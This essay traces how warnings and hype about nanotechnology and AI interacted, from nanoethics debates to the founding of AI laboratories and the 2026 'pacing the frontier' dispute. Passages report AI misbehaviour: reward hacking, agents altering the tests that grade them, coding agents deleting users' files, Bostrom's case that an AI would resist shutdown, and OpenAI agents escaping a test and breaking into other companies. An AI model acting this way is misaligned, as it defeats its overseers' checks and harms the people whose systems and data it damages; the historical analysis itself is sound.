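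The averages hid opposite changes in two groups. The researchers had measured whether people preferred a hierarchical or an egalitarian society, and whether they put individual freedom or collective welfare first. Without the extra information, 54% of hierarchical individualists and the same share of egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. With it, the first group became more favourable and the second less favourable. *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*, the Cultural Cognition Project's summary of its own research, adds that people with pro-technology values were much more likely to have heard of nanotechnology. Their values could explain both their knowledge and their approval.

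The experiment is good evidence against the familiarity hypothesis but weaker evidence about how opinion develops over time. The informed group was divided into four combinations of values, which left small subgroups of fewer than 90 people on average. Participants in the informed group read two paragraphs in a survey that took about ten minutes, and the researchers did not follow up with them.

Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, described two further experiments. In one, people tended to adopt the view of whichever fictional expert seemed to share their values. When people saw experts with values like theirs on both sides, groups with different values moved closer together. This suggests that a middle-ground agenda would be more credible if its researchers visibly disagreed about politics. In the other experiment, people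 thought nanotechnology was riskier when the researchers emphasised how it could reduce other dangers, such as arsenic in groundwater or biological weapons. Anxiety about those dangers apparently spread to nanotechnology itself. Promoters who advertise a technology as protection against a frightening threat may therefore cause some alarm about the technology, even without critics.

Kahan and Rejeski warned that nanotechnology was "poised to go down the same path" as nuclear power and GM crops. No comparable national dispute followed, perhaps because most people read very little about nanotechnology. Kahan and Rejeski also urged every major nanotechnology funding programme to pay for research on risk communication, their own field, so fear of a backlash could attract money too.

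### Revolutionary to funders, familiar to regulators

Promoters wanted nanotechnology to look new to funders and ordinary to anyone worried about its risks. Sparrow gives many examples. A report announcing the American research programme promised the next industrial revolution and changes to almost every manufactured object. But when readers might be worried, writers pointed out that car tyres had long contained nanoscale carbon, that Roman glassmakers had used gold and silver nanoparticles, and that nanoscale structures had existed in nature for billions of years. *Expansions of Nanotechnology* calls this a "dual repertoire".

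Sparrow found a second contradiction, in arguments about regulation. Promoters said nobody could stop nanotechnology, so regulating it was futile, but also that it needed more public money and friendlier laws to deliver its benefits. A careful promoter could reconcile these claims by arguing that some country would develop the technology, though perhaps not their own. Critics tended to reverse the pattern, stressing how revolutionary nanotechnology was when they wanted people to be suspicious of it.

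The claim that nanotechnology is familiar matters most for safety research, because it implies that no new tests are needed. Several reports noted that people already breathe nanoparticles from diesel engines, forest fires and sea air. Sparrow objected that some of these particles kill thousands of people a year. Engineered particles also have uniform sizes and particular structures, so they may behave differently from the particles people already breathe. A company that sells a powder because it reacts unusually can't assume that the powder will act like the ordinary material in someone's lungs. The Royal Society's 2004 advice to regulators rested on the same reasoning.

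Advocates claim a revolution, sceptics respond with fears of new risks, and advocates then insist that little has changed. Steve Rayner, a British social scientist, called this sequence the "novelty trap" (recounted in Shelley-Egan and De Jong, *From Nano to Quantum*, 2025). Each side reacts directly to the other, and the advocates' reassurance is hard to believe because they had promised a revolution.

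### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, thought that ethicists were making speculative promises more credible. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, mainly criticised debates about human enhancement, such as unlimited lifespans or machines that read thoughts. His argument has four premises:

1. Speakers begin with a conditional, such as "if this technology becomes possible, it will have these consequences".
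2. They then drop the "if" and treat the consequences as demanding attention now.
3. The technology is remote, and nobody has given good evidence that it is coming.
4. Ethical concern is scarce, so debating incredible futures takes it away from present problems.

Nordmann concluded that ethicists should stop debating such futures as though they were forecasts, but could still use them as thought experiments, as philosophers use fiction.

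The second premise is easiest to see in debates about life extension. Nordmann accepted that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. He objected when this hypothetical question turned into the claim that anyone who doubts today's research is complicit in murder.

Extrapolation can also turn an "if" into a prediction. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, paralysed patients could send a computer two bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 a few years later, and at that rate of progress communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that no existing trend led from controlling a device through concentration to transmitting thoughts. In 2023 teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported brain implants that turned paralysed people's attempted speech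 into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too optimistic about the date but not absurd. The implants picked up signals for moving the mouth and throat, so Nordmann was right to distinguish such devices from thought-reading.

Nordmann also accused enthusiasts of reversing the burden of proof. People who warned about global warming had to show that the trend was real before anyone debated what to do. By contrast, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that any scenario for 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence "is making a big assumption". Nordmann thought this treated a lack of certainty as reason enough for concern. This example has aged the worst of all those he gave, since by 2026 AI systems could match experts at many kinds of work.

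Nordmann criticised opponents of enhancement as well as supporters. He wrote that even those who rejected such a future with moral outrage helped to make it credible. Vinsel's term "criti-hype" describes the same mistake. Nordmann wanted ethicists to look instead at existing technologies, such as electrodes deep in the brain that can change a patient's mood, networks of radio tags that track objects, and new materials that might become as important as plastics.

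### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that the focus on speculation was a distraction. She argued that ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, and that preparing for an unlikely outcome can be worthwhile if the harm would be severe enough. She added that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance until it was too late to change course.

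Her reply has force, but it depends on the probability assigned to the speculative hazard. Suppose one hazard will certainly kill 100 people, and another has a one in 1,000 chance of killing a million. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first and 1,000 for the second, so the speculative hazard deserves more attention if work on either would be equally effective. If its chance is really one in a million, its expected toll falls to one death, and the certain hazard deserves more attention. Two reasonable people could easily disagree by a factor of 1,000 about the risk from a machine that nobody knows how to build.

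Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, proposed a way to narrow such disagreements, which he called vision assessment. He recounts the complaint that nanoethics had become too futuristic, and notes that if it were true, large parts of the field would be misguided. He wanted analysts to separate the established knowledge in a vision of the future from its assumptions and value judgements, and then ask how well each part was supported, instead of accepting or dismissing the vision whole. Nordmann also endorsed this approach. Freitas had done something similar for grey goo when he calculated how much heat the replicators would release.

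Others looked for cases where speculation is useful. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, argued that it can bring out values and questions that people would otherwise miss. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic*, was more doubtful about its use in practical ethics, where unrealistic scenarios can do harm by diverting attention from urgent issues. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* treats anticipation as necessary when a technology is likely to do serious harm before anyone can develop a remedy.

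These replies don't refute Nordmann's first two premises, because dropping an "if" is a mistake whatever the stakes. The third has to be checked separately for each technology. The fourth is the crowding-out claim applied to ethics, and he supported it with no count of papers, hours or grants. The supply of ethical concern was not fixed, since nanoethics had grown from almost nothing after 2003, partly with money from nanotechnology programmes. The field also paid attention to present hazards. Shelley-Egan and De Jong describe early work that reduced ethics to whether people would accept the risks of nanoparticles, and Nordmann noted that the toxicity of nanoparticles had started a new discussion of how to govern risk. A philosopher who writes about immortality has less time for brain implants, but that doesn't show that the field neglected them, still less that toxicologists lost funding.

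### Anticipatory governance

Some social scientists wanted to change how research was done instead of commenting from outside. In 2002 David Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed real-time technology assessment, in which social scientists study a technology's possible effects while laboratories are still developing it. This grew into a broader programme called anticipatory governance, in which researchers work out several plausible futures instead of predicting one, ask the public what they think of these futures, and bring social scientists into laboratories. The US National Science Foundation funded a large centre for this work at Arizona State University.

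The best evidence that this approach could influence funding comes from Britain. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council consulted the public before inviting proposals on nanotechnology in medicine. Participants favoured preventing disease and detecting it early, but were wary of devices that would diagnose and treat people automatically. The council took these preferences into account in its call. The next year, it asked applicants who wanted to use nanotechnology to capture carbon dioxide to list the wider risks of their projects and say who would manage them. Many named the danger nanomaterials posed to laboratory workers, a safety question that research can address.

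In March 2008 the Arizona centre and its partners brought together 74 citizens at six sites across the United States to discuss human enhancement. Part of a limited budget for public deliberation therefore went to the kind of future that Nordmann wanted ethicists to set aside. The citizens wrote recommendations, but there is little sign that their recommendations changed what agencies funded.

DEEPEN, a European project on nanotechnology and ethics, ran from 2006 to 2009. According to Shelley-Egan and De Jong, the project argued that responsible development had become a conversation anyone could join because it never ended in a decision with winners and losers. Discussing ethics brought people together but seldom achieved much more. Joly later added that anticipatory governance pays too little attention to the past and present, and to who has the power to set research agendas.

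### From nanotechnology to quantum technology

Shelley-Egan, who had worked on DEEPEN, and De Jong compared nanotechnology with quantum technology, which uses quantum physics for computing, measurement and secure communication. They judge that quantum technology is roughly where nanotechnology was in the 2000s, and that its ethicists again have incentives, including the need for funding, to exaggerate how new everything is. They recommend starting with lessons from earlier technologies, such as that regulators tend to define risk narrowly as health, safety and environmental harm. They also warn against the "nothing-new trap", in which people dismiss real differences as old worries.

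Their comparison is an interpretation rather than a measurement, but it identifies a useful difference. Governments and companies still dominate the discussion of quantum technology, and campaign groups have hardly taken part. If alarm grows there, competition among critics for attention is unlikely to have started it.

Quantum computing also offers an "if and then" that does justify acting now. If someone builds a large enough quantum computer, it will break much of the encryption in use today. Peter Shor published the method in 1994, so the mechanism is not in doubt. Spies can store encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists, and replacing encryption worldwide takes many years. The US standards agency therefore published its first replacement standards in 2024, before anyone had built such a machine.

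## Artificial intelligence from 2000 to 2021, when warnings helped to found laboratories and a research field

In 2000 a machine as intelligent as a person was about as speculative as Drexler's assemblers. Most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) worked on narrow tasks, such as recognising handwriting. A small group on the edge of the field was more interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual work that people do, and in superintelligence, which would far surpass them. People in this group wrote the best-known warnings about such machines and helped to finance the companies that set out to build them.

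### From building superintelligence to fearing it

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good argued that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that did it better than any person could design a better machine, which could then do the same. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded an institute to bring this about, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He realised in 2001 that the result might not be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. He still had high hopes for the technology, and Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, lists perfect health and immortality among his ambitions for humanity.

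The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the fullest case for alarm in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, so a very capable machine could pursue a trivial one, such as making paperclips. Almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. If its abilities also grew quickly, people might not get a chance to correct a badly chosen goal. Critics could accept the first two claims and still doubt that abilities would grow so fast, or that engineers would build a machine that pursued one goal without limit.

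Elon Musk recommended the book in August 2014 and said AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, also read it. According to Project Flux's *A look back to Sam Altman's AGI timeline*, he described superhuman machine intelligence in 2015 as perhaps the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

Many AI specialists took no part in this debate. For *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019, and concluded that public figures without technical training had driven both the utopian and the dystopian views of AI. The specialists complained that hype made people expect or fear too much, but many admitted exaggerating slightly to win funding. The founders of the new laboratories, by contrast, included leading specialists who shared the fears.

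### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2006 Yudkowsky's institute started an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with the investor Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose predictions had alarmed Bill Joy. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, spoke there in 2010, the year he founded DeepMind in London with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine history of the company, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the lecture was only a pretext for meeting Thiel. Business Insider reports that he interested Thiel by talking about chess and that Thiel went on to invest about $2.25m.

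Yudkowsky and Soares now regard their institute's part in the introduction with "ambivalence or regret". But DeepMind's founders had some concern about the danger themselves. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century. Musk also invested in the company, and said he did so to keep an eye on developments in AI.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which frightened some people who had read Bostrom. On 25 May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that the idea was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman described the plan as "the distributed version of the future that seems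 the safest". They launched OpenAI that December as a non-profit.

These messages became public through a lawsuit and appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The collection also includes a 2017 email in which two other co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, resisted Musk's wish to control OpenAI. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's concern that Hassabis could create one, but thought it a bad idea to set up OpenAI so that Musk could become a dictator instead. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk had complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

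The emails are better evidence than later recollections, because Altman wrote the first ones before OpenAI existed and presumably did not expect strangers to read them. But they don't prove that fear was the only motive, since Altman also promised the staff start-up-like pay and was writing to a rich man whose fears he knew.

Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. The company later said they founded it because AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, "but we aren't confident it will go well". Jaan Tallinn, a co-developer of Skype who had long given money to Yudkowsky's institute, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124m.

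In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the full message, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Altman credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funding and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have meant it partly as a taunt. Yudkowsky had said that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation, and *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023) suggests that Altman was trolling him. The claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else therefore deserves little weight, but the emails and MIRI's own account support the more specific claims.

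### Whether someone would have built them anyway

Critics with very different politics blame the people who warned about AI for the race to build it. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses them of doing their best to accelerate what they fear. Landau-Taylor (2025) writes in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that in 2013 he asked two leaders of the movement, including the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up AI research. He reports that both already knew the argument and thought it entirely plausible.

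Landau-Taylor exaggerates some of the links. He calls Tallinn a critical early investor in DeepMind, but Tallinn has said that his fund missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of the company. In a forum discussion of *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, commenters also point out that he ignores technical safety research, which was one of the main reasons for wanting more time.

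The usual defence of the warnings is that the laboratories, or others like them, would have appeared anyway. In 2012 a team in Toronto that included Sutskever won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. Large companies quickly hired people who understood the method. In 2017 researchers at Google, whose AI work did not result from the warnings, invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Musk might also have funded a rival to Google for some other reason.

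Altman's recollections count against this defence. He told an interviewer that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that pursuing it could ruin a career (Fortune (2025)). When hardly anyone would finance AGI, the few investors who took superintelligence seriously mattered more. OpenAI also bet more heavily than Google on ever larger language models. People in the safety movement have guessed that its part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic brought AGI closer by anything from six months to more than a decade, but nobody has a good way to check these guesses.

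Powerful AI would likely have arrived without the warnings, though probably later. This is consistent with coupling, which requires only that warnings caused some of the promotion and investment that followed. The evidence is stronger for OpenAI than for any link between promoters and critics of GM crops or nanotechnology, because OpenAI's founders wrote down their reasons at the time.

The atomic bomb, Altman's chosen comparison, had a similar origin. Audétat recounts that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read a novel by H. G. Wells about a war with atomic bombs, and that he later warned that the United States had to build one before Nazi Germany did. Szilard was right that the bomb was possible, but his warning was wrong about the race, because Germany never came close to building one.

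### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

The alarm also led to safety research. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. The podcast episode *The Scouts* describes the debate at the time as "completely dysfunctional". Outsiders such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom voiced concern, while AI researchers ignored the subject or felt threatened by it. In January 2015 Tegmark brought about 80 people from both groups to a hotel in Puerto Rico, without journalists.

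The open letter that came out of the meeting did not mention extinction. It called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and suggested that AI might help to end disease and poverty. An accompanying document divided the technical work into four questions:

- Verification: does the system meet its specification?
- Validity: does the specification describe what people want?
- Security: can attackers interfere with the system?
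- Control: can people correct the system once it is running?

These questions apply to a driverless car as much as to a superintelligence, so people who disagreed about the future could all sign the letter. The signatories included Musk, Stephen Hawking, DeepMind's founders and many university researchers. Within days, Musk pledged $10m. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7m to 37 projects, some of it from Open Philanthropy, an American foundation. The largest grant, $1.5m, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy, but most of the others paid for technical or policy work by university researchers. One project studied how a machine could infer what people want from their behaviour.

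*Timeline of AI safety* names Musk and Open Philanthropy as key funders of the safety field in these years, and both also funded OpenAI. Open Philanthropy gave it $30m in 2017, and the foundation's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. A commenter in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* thinks this was quite likely the foundation's best grant. OpenAI received about $130m in donations over several years, nearly 19 times as much as the Puerto Rico grants. The comparison is rough because OpenAI spent some of that money on safety, but the same alarm evidently led donors to give far more for building AI than for that first round of safety research.

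In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting, this time at Asilomar, where biologists had discussed recombinant DNA in 1975. The participants voted on draft principles and kept the 23 that had at least 90% support. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and investment in AI should be accompanied by funding for research on its beneficial uses. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Sutskever signed the principles.

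The 2017 Asilomar AI principles were weaker than the rules biologists drew up at Asilomar in 1975. The biologists matched particular experiments to particular levels of containment, and the National Institutes of Health made their rules a condition of funding. The AI principles were voluntary and included no containment levels, tests or penalties.

### Five problems for a cleaning robot

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a more practical paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It dealt with accidents, meaning harm that designers did not intend, and used an office-cleaning robot as its running example. It argued that researchers could study accidents in existing systems without settling what superintelligence would do. One of the Puerto Rico grants supported a co-author, Paul Christiano.

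| Problem | The cleaning robot | What became of it by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is the fastest way to reach the dirt | Coding agents sometimes deleted files or databases that users wanted to keep |
| Reward hacking | Covers its camera so that it sees no mess | Became common, with agents altering the tests that graded them |
| Scalable oversight | Has to tell a sweet wrapper from a lost phone without asking the owner every time | Grew into a large field, but people still struggle to check work beyond their own expertise |
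| Safe exploration | Tries new ways of mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket | Mattered less for chatbots that learned from text, but returned with agents that act on live systems |
| Distributional shift | Uses methods from the office on a factory floor | Larger models coped better with unfamiliar material, but unusual requests could still get round their safety training |

The first two problems arise when designers give the robot the wrong objective. If it loses a point for every mess it sees, it can get a perfect score by seeing nothing. If it gains a point for every mess it cleans, it can earn more points by making new messes. Designers could try to prevent side effects by penalising any change to the room, but then the robot might stop people from moving their chairs. Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are right but impractical to check often. The last two problems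 can occur even with a good objective, because the robot has to learn by trial and error and may later encounter unfamiliar conditions.

Researchers soon demonstrated reward hacking in real software. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned a boat-racing game in which players earned points by hitting targets. The program drove in circles without ever finishing the race, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players even though its boat kept catching fire. Nine years later METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 model exploited flaws in the scoring in about three in ten attempts at one set of research tasks.

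Some of the safety research funded out of alarm about AI had a less expected effect, which was to make the technology easier to sell. In 2017, in work on oversight, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking a person about 900 times which of two short clips looked better. A second program learned to predict the person's choices, and the figure then practised moves that the program predicted the person would prefer. OpenAI later used this method to make its language models follow instructions and to help turn them into ChatGPT.

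### How 47% of jobs came to be at risk

The most widely repeated warning about AI in these years concerned jobs. Frey and Osborne, the two Oxford researchers behind the 47% forecast, used descriptions of 702 occupations from a US government database. They and a group of AI researchers labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not. An algorithm then learned which features separated the two groups, such as how much originality or persuasion a job needed, and estimated the probability that each of the 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations above a chosen threshold of 70% employed 47% of American workers. Frey and Osborne wrote that they were not estimating how many jobs would disappear.

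They published the paper in September 2013. By January 2014 a *Huffington Post* headline read "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034", which presented a risk in one country as a certainty with a date. Larger numbers followed. The consulting firm McKinsey suggested that machines could replace 400 to 800 million workers by 2030, and some commentators spoke of machines replacing workers in 99% of jobs. In 2017 a pupil at a Swiss school told Audétat that everything he was learning would soon be useless. A few days earlier, a well-known pundit had said on Swiss television that schools were teaching pupils whom AI would wreck.

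Audétat attributes the success of such predictions mainly to a loss of faith in brighter promises. He adds that investors were looking for a new subject after enthusiasm for nanotechnology faded around 2010, and that smartphones had made algorithms part of daily life. Large technology companies produced much of this gloomy material themselves. A prediction that a product will replace half the workforce frightens workers, but investors can also take it as a sign of how large the market could be.

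Audétat writes that the excitement ended almost overnight in March 2018, when a driverless Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona and the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke. In his account, more cautious estimates then received attention, including one that only 9% of American jobs were at risk. Economists had published that estimate for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 2016, which strengthens his case that the media had passed over moderate numbers. Their figure was lower because they looked at what individual workers did, and many people in "automatable" occupations also did things that machines could not.

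### Vinsel's case against criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He complained that some critics take start-ups' press releases "and cover them with hellscapes", and argued that these critics help the promoters and neglect problems people already have. He borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems it would be nice to have. Critics can also gain from criti-hype. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* discussed the essay, and its presenter admitted that Vice's technology desk was often fond of criti-hype.

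Vinsel's main examples came from social media. In the 2020 film *The Social Dilemma*, former employees of technology companies described apps that could steer people's behaviour. Shoshana Zuboff made a similar argument in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Vinsel objected that the film and the book offered too little evidence for such powers, which the companies were also advertising to their customers. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* recounts that the writer Cory Doctorow has since mocked the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling to Meta's investors.

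Some evidence supports Vinsel. In a 2012 experiment on nearly 700,000 people, Facebook hid some cheerful posts from users' feeds for a week. The affected users' own posts then contained about one fewer positive word per thousand. The effect was real but tiny, although a week-long experiment cannot show the effects of years of use.

Cambridge Analytica, which claimed to influence voters with psychological profiles, is another example. Audétat, himself a critic of hype, writes that its malpractice played a role in the Brexit referendum. But Britain's data protection regulator reported in 2020 that the firm had not worked on the referendum campaign beyond some initial enquiries, and that it used mostly common methods.

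The argument rests on the unstated premise that the promoters' claims are false. If the claims are true, a critic who accepts them is well informed. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and by Vinsel's reasoning Szilard's fear of an atomic bomb could have looked like criti-hype. A true warning can still act as an advertisement, as Altman's emails show. The problem then is what people do with the warning, and telling critics to stop believing the promoters won't solve it.

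In *Start Where the Pain Is* (Critical Studies of Education & Technology), Vinsel later advised scholars to study technologies that already harm people instead of emerging ones that few people use. This is sensible if the promises made about emerging technologies fail, but if they come true, researchers who waited for the harm will have started late. The five problems that Amodei and his colleagues described in 2016 were mostly hypothetical for the public at the time, and became practical as companies released more capable systems.

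By 2026 the large claims about AI's abilities had held up much better than the claims about mind control on Facebook. This removes one objection to Bostrom's warning but does not prove it, because his argument also depends on separate claims about what goals machines acquire and whether they resist correction. Researchers can test parts of those claims on existing models.

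## Artificial intelligence from 2022 to 2026 and the charge that alarm is promotion

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and about 100 million people had used it by the following February. Until then, superintelligence had mostly interested a small group of researchers, investors and campaigners. Now legislators began to discuss it too, and the companies that warned of disaster had products to sell.

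### Three camps

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed this second statement.

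The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was among those who promised that AI would bring abundance. He published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023, and in a manifesto that October he called preventing an AI that would have saved lives "a form of murder". Ingo Potrykus had said much the same about opponents of Golden Rice.

A third camp thinks the other two exaggerate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity. They expected its effects to be large but to take decades, because organisations are slow to rearrange their work around an invention. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna were harsher in *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that promoters and doomsayers both advertise a power that the products lack. This is close to Vinsel's complaint about criti-hype.

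| Question | Those who warn of extinction | Those who promise abundance | Those who think both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI soon outdo experts at most work? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the companies need much stricter rules? | Yes | No | Mostly yes, for present harms |
| Should extinction be at the centre of policy? | Yes | No | No |

Each row puts a different pair on the same side, so a two-team debate can easily mislead its audience. In Toronto in June 2023, Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that AI threatened humanity's existence. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who expected enormous benefits, and Melanie Mitchell, who doubted that machines were close to being that powerful. LeCun and Mitchell both thought Bengio and Tegmark were wrong, but they disagreed with each other about nearly everything else.

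The leaders of the big laboratories belong to both of the first two camps. Like Drexler in 1986, they derive the promise and the danger from the same premise. That position is consistent, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* observed that critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing" when companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development.

### How chatbots became a sensation

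*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examined the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent people in technology, and 86 *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Four themes recurred. Companies presented programs that predict text as if they were sources of knowledge. OpenAI's landing page said "Ask me anything", although ChatGPT often made up its answers. Users and journalists then panicked about uncanny behaviour, as when Microsoft's chatbot told a reporter to leave his wife. Newspapers described a battle between technology giants. Finally, public figures spoke of an apocalypse or an almost religious mission.

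The press seems to have been more responsible than the executives for the talk of a battle. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the *New York Times* that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. This supports Audétat and Brown's view that journalists and promoters produce hype together.

Bareis also argues that talk of apocalypse silenced questions about who owns the models and the data, and drew attention away from misinformation. The evidence for this is weaker. Bareis interpreted texts and did not count articles on neglected subjects before and after the open letters, and the *New York Times* sample consisted of articles about chatbots' abilities. One of the study's own examples is evidence against the claim, since Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy for about a month in 2023, when talk of extinction was at its height. Survey experiments have since tested more directly whether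 such talk distracts people from other harms.

Bareis defines hype as promoting a value that is "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". A researcher who starts from that definition can describe how a warning spread, but has already assumed that the warning is wrong. The 17 people include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of neural networks who were not selling chatbots of their own. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

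### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook even Altman, a leading advocate of fast progress. He said developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

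A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support international work on the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

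Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and more capable agents that misbehaved as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. By that evening Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed the general direction.

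On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He listed five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. He also wanted the government to be able to block training or releases, but still rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

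David Sacks, who co-chairs President Donald Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but small developers of custom models could not. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) noted that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the first essay.

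Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wanted a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an agreement with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported much of the plan but thought Anthropic's safety standards were still far too low. Part of the disagreement is over what "pacing" means. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that nobody has settled what it would involve, so opponents attack measures that supporters don't want, and supporters claim benefits that it may not bring.

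### Testing the charge

Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, puts the accusation bluntly: Anthropic already has a marketing department, and its name is "existential risk". The accusation combines four claims:

1. Company leaders gain from warning about catastrophe.
2. Investors and customers treat the warnings as a reason to buy.
3. The leaders warn for that reason, and not because they believe what they say.
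4. The rules they ask for protect them from competitors.

The first is partly true, by Amodei's own account. He wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. A reputation for caution therefore attracts scarce researchers. Warnings also carry political risks. Curi (2026) found in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House advisers described the industry's leaders as a political liability. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary", and several Democrats saw an easy election issue.

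Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading after the second essay. That implies an earlier price of about $91.50, up from below $83 the previous week, so the shares had already risen by more than 8% without the essay. On the same day, Anthropic also announced a discovery in cryptography and disclosed that it was delaying work on its next model, which investors would not usually welcome. One morning's trading can't show how much the essay contributed to the rise, if at all.

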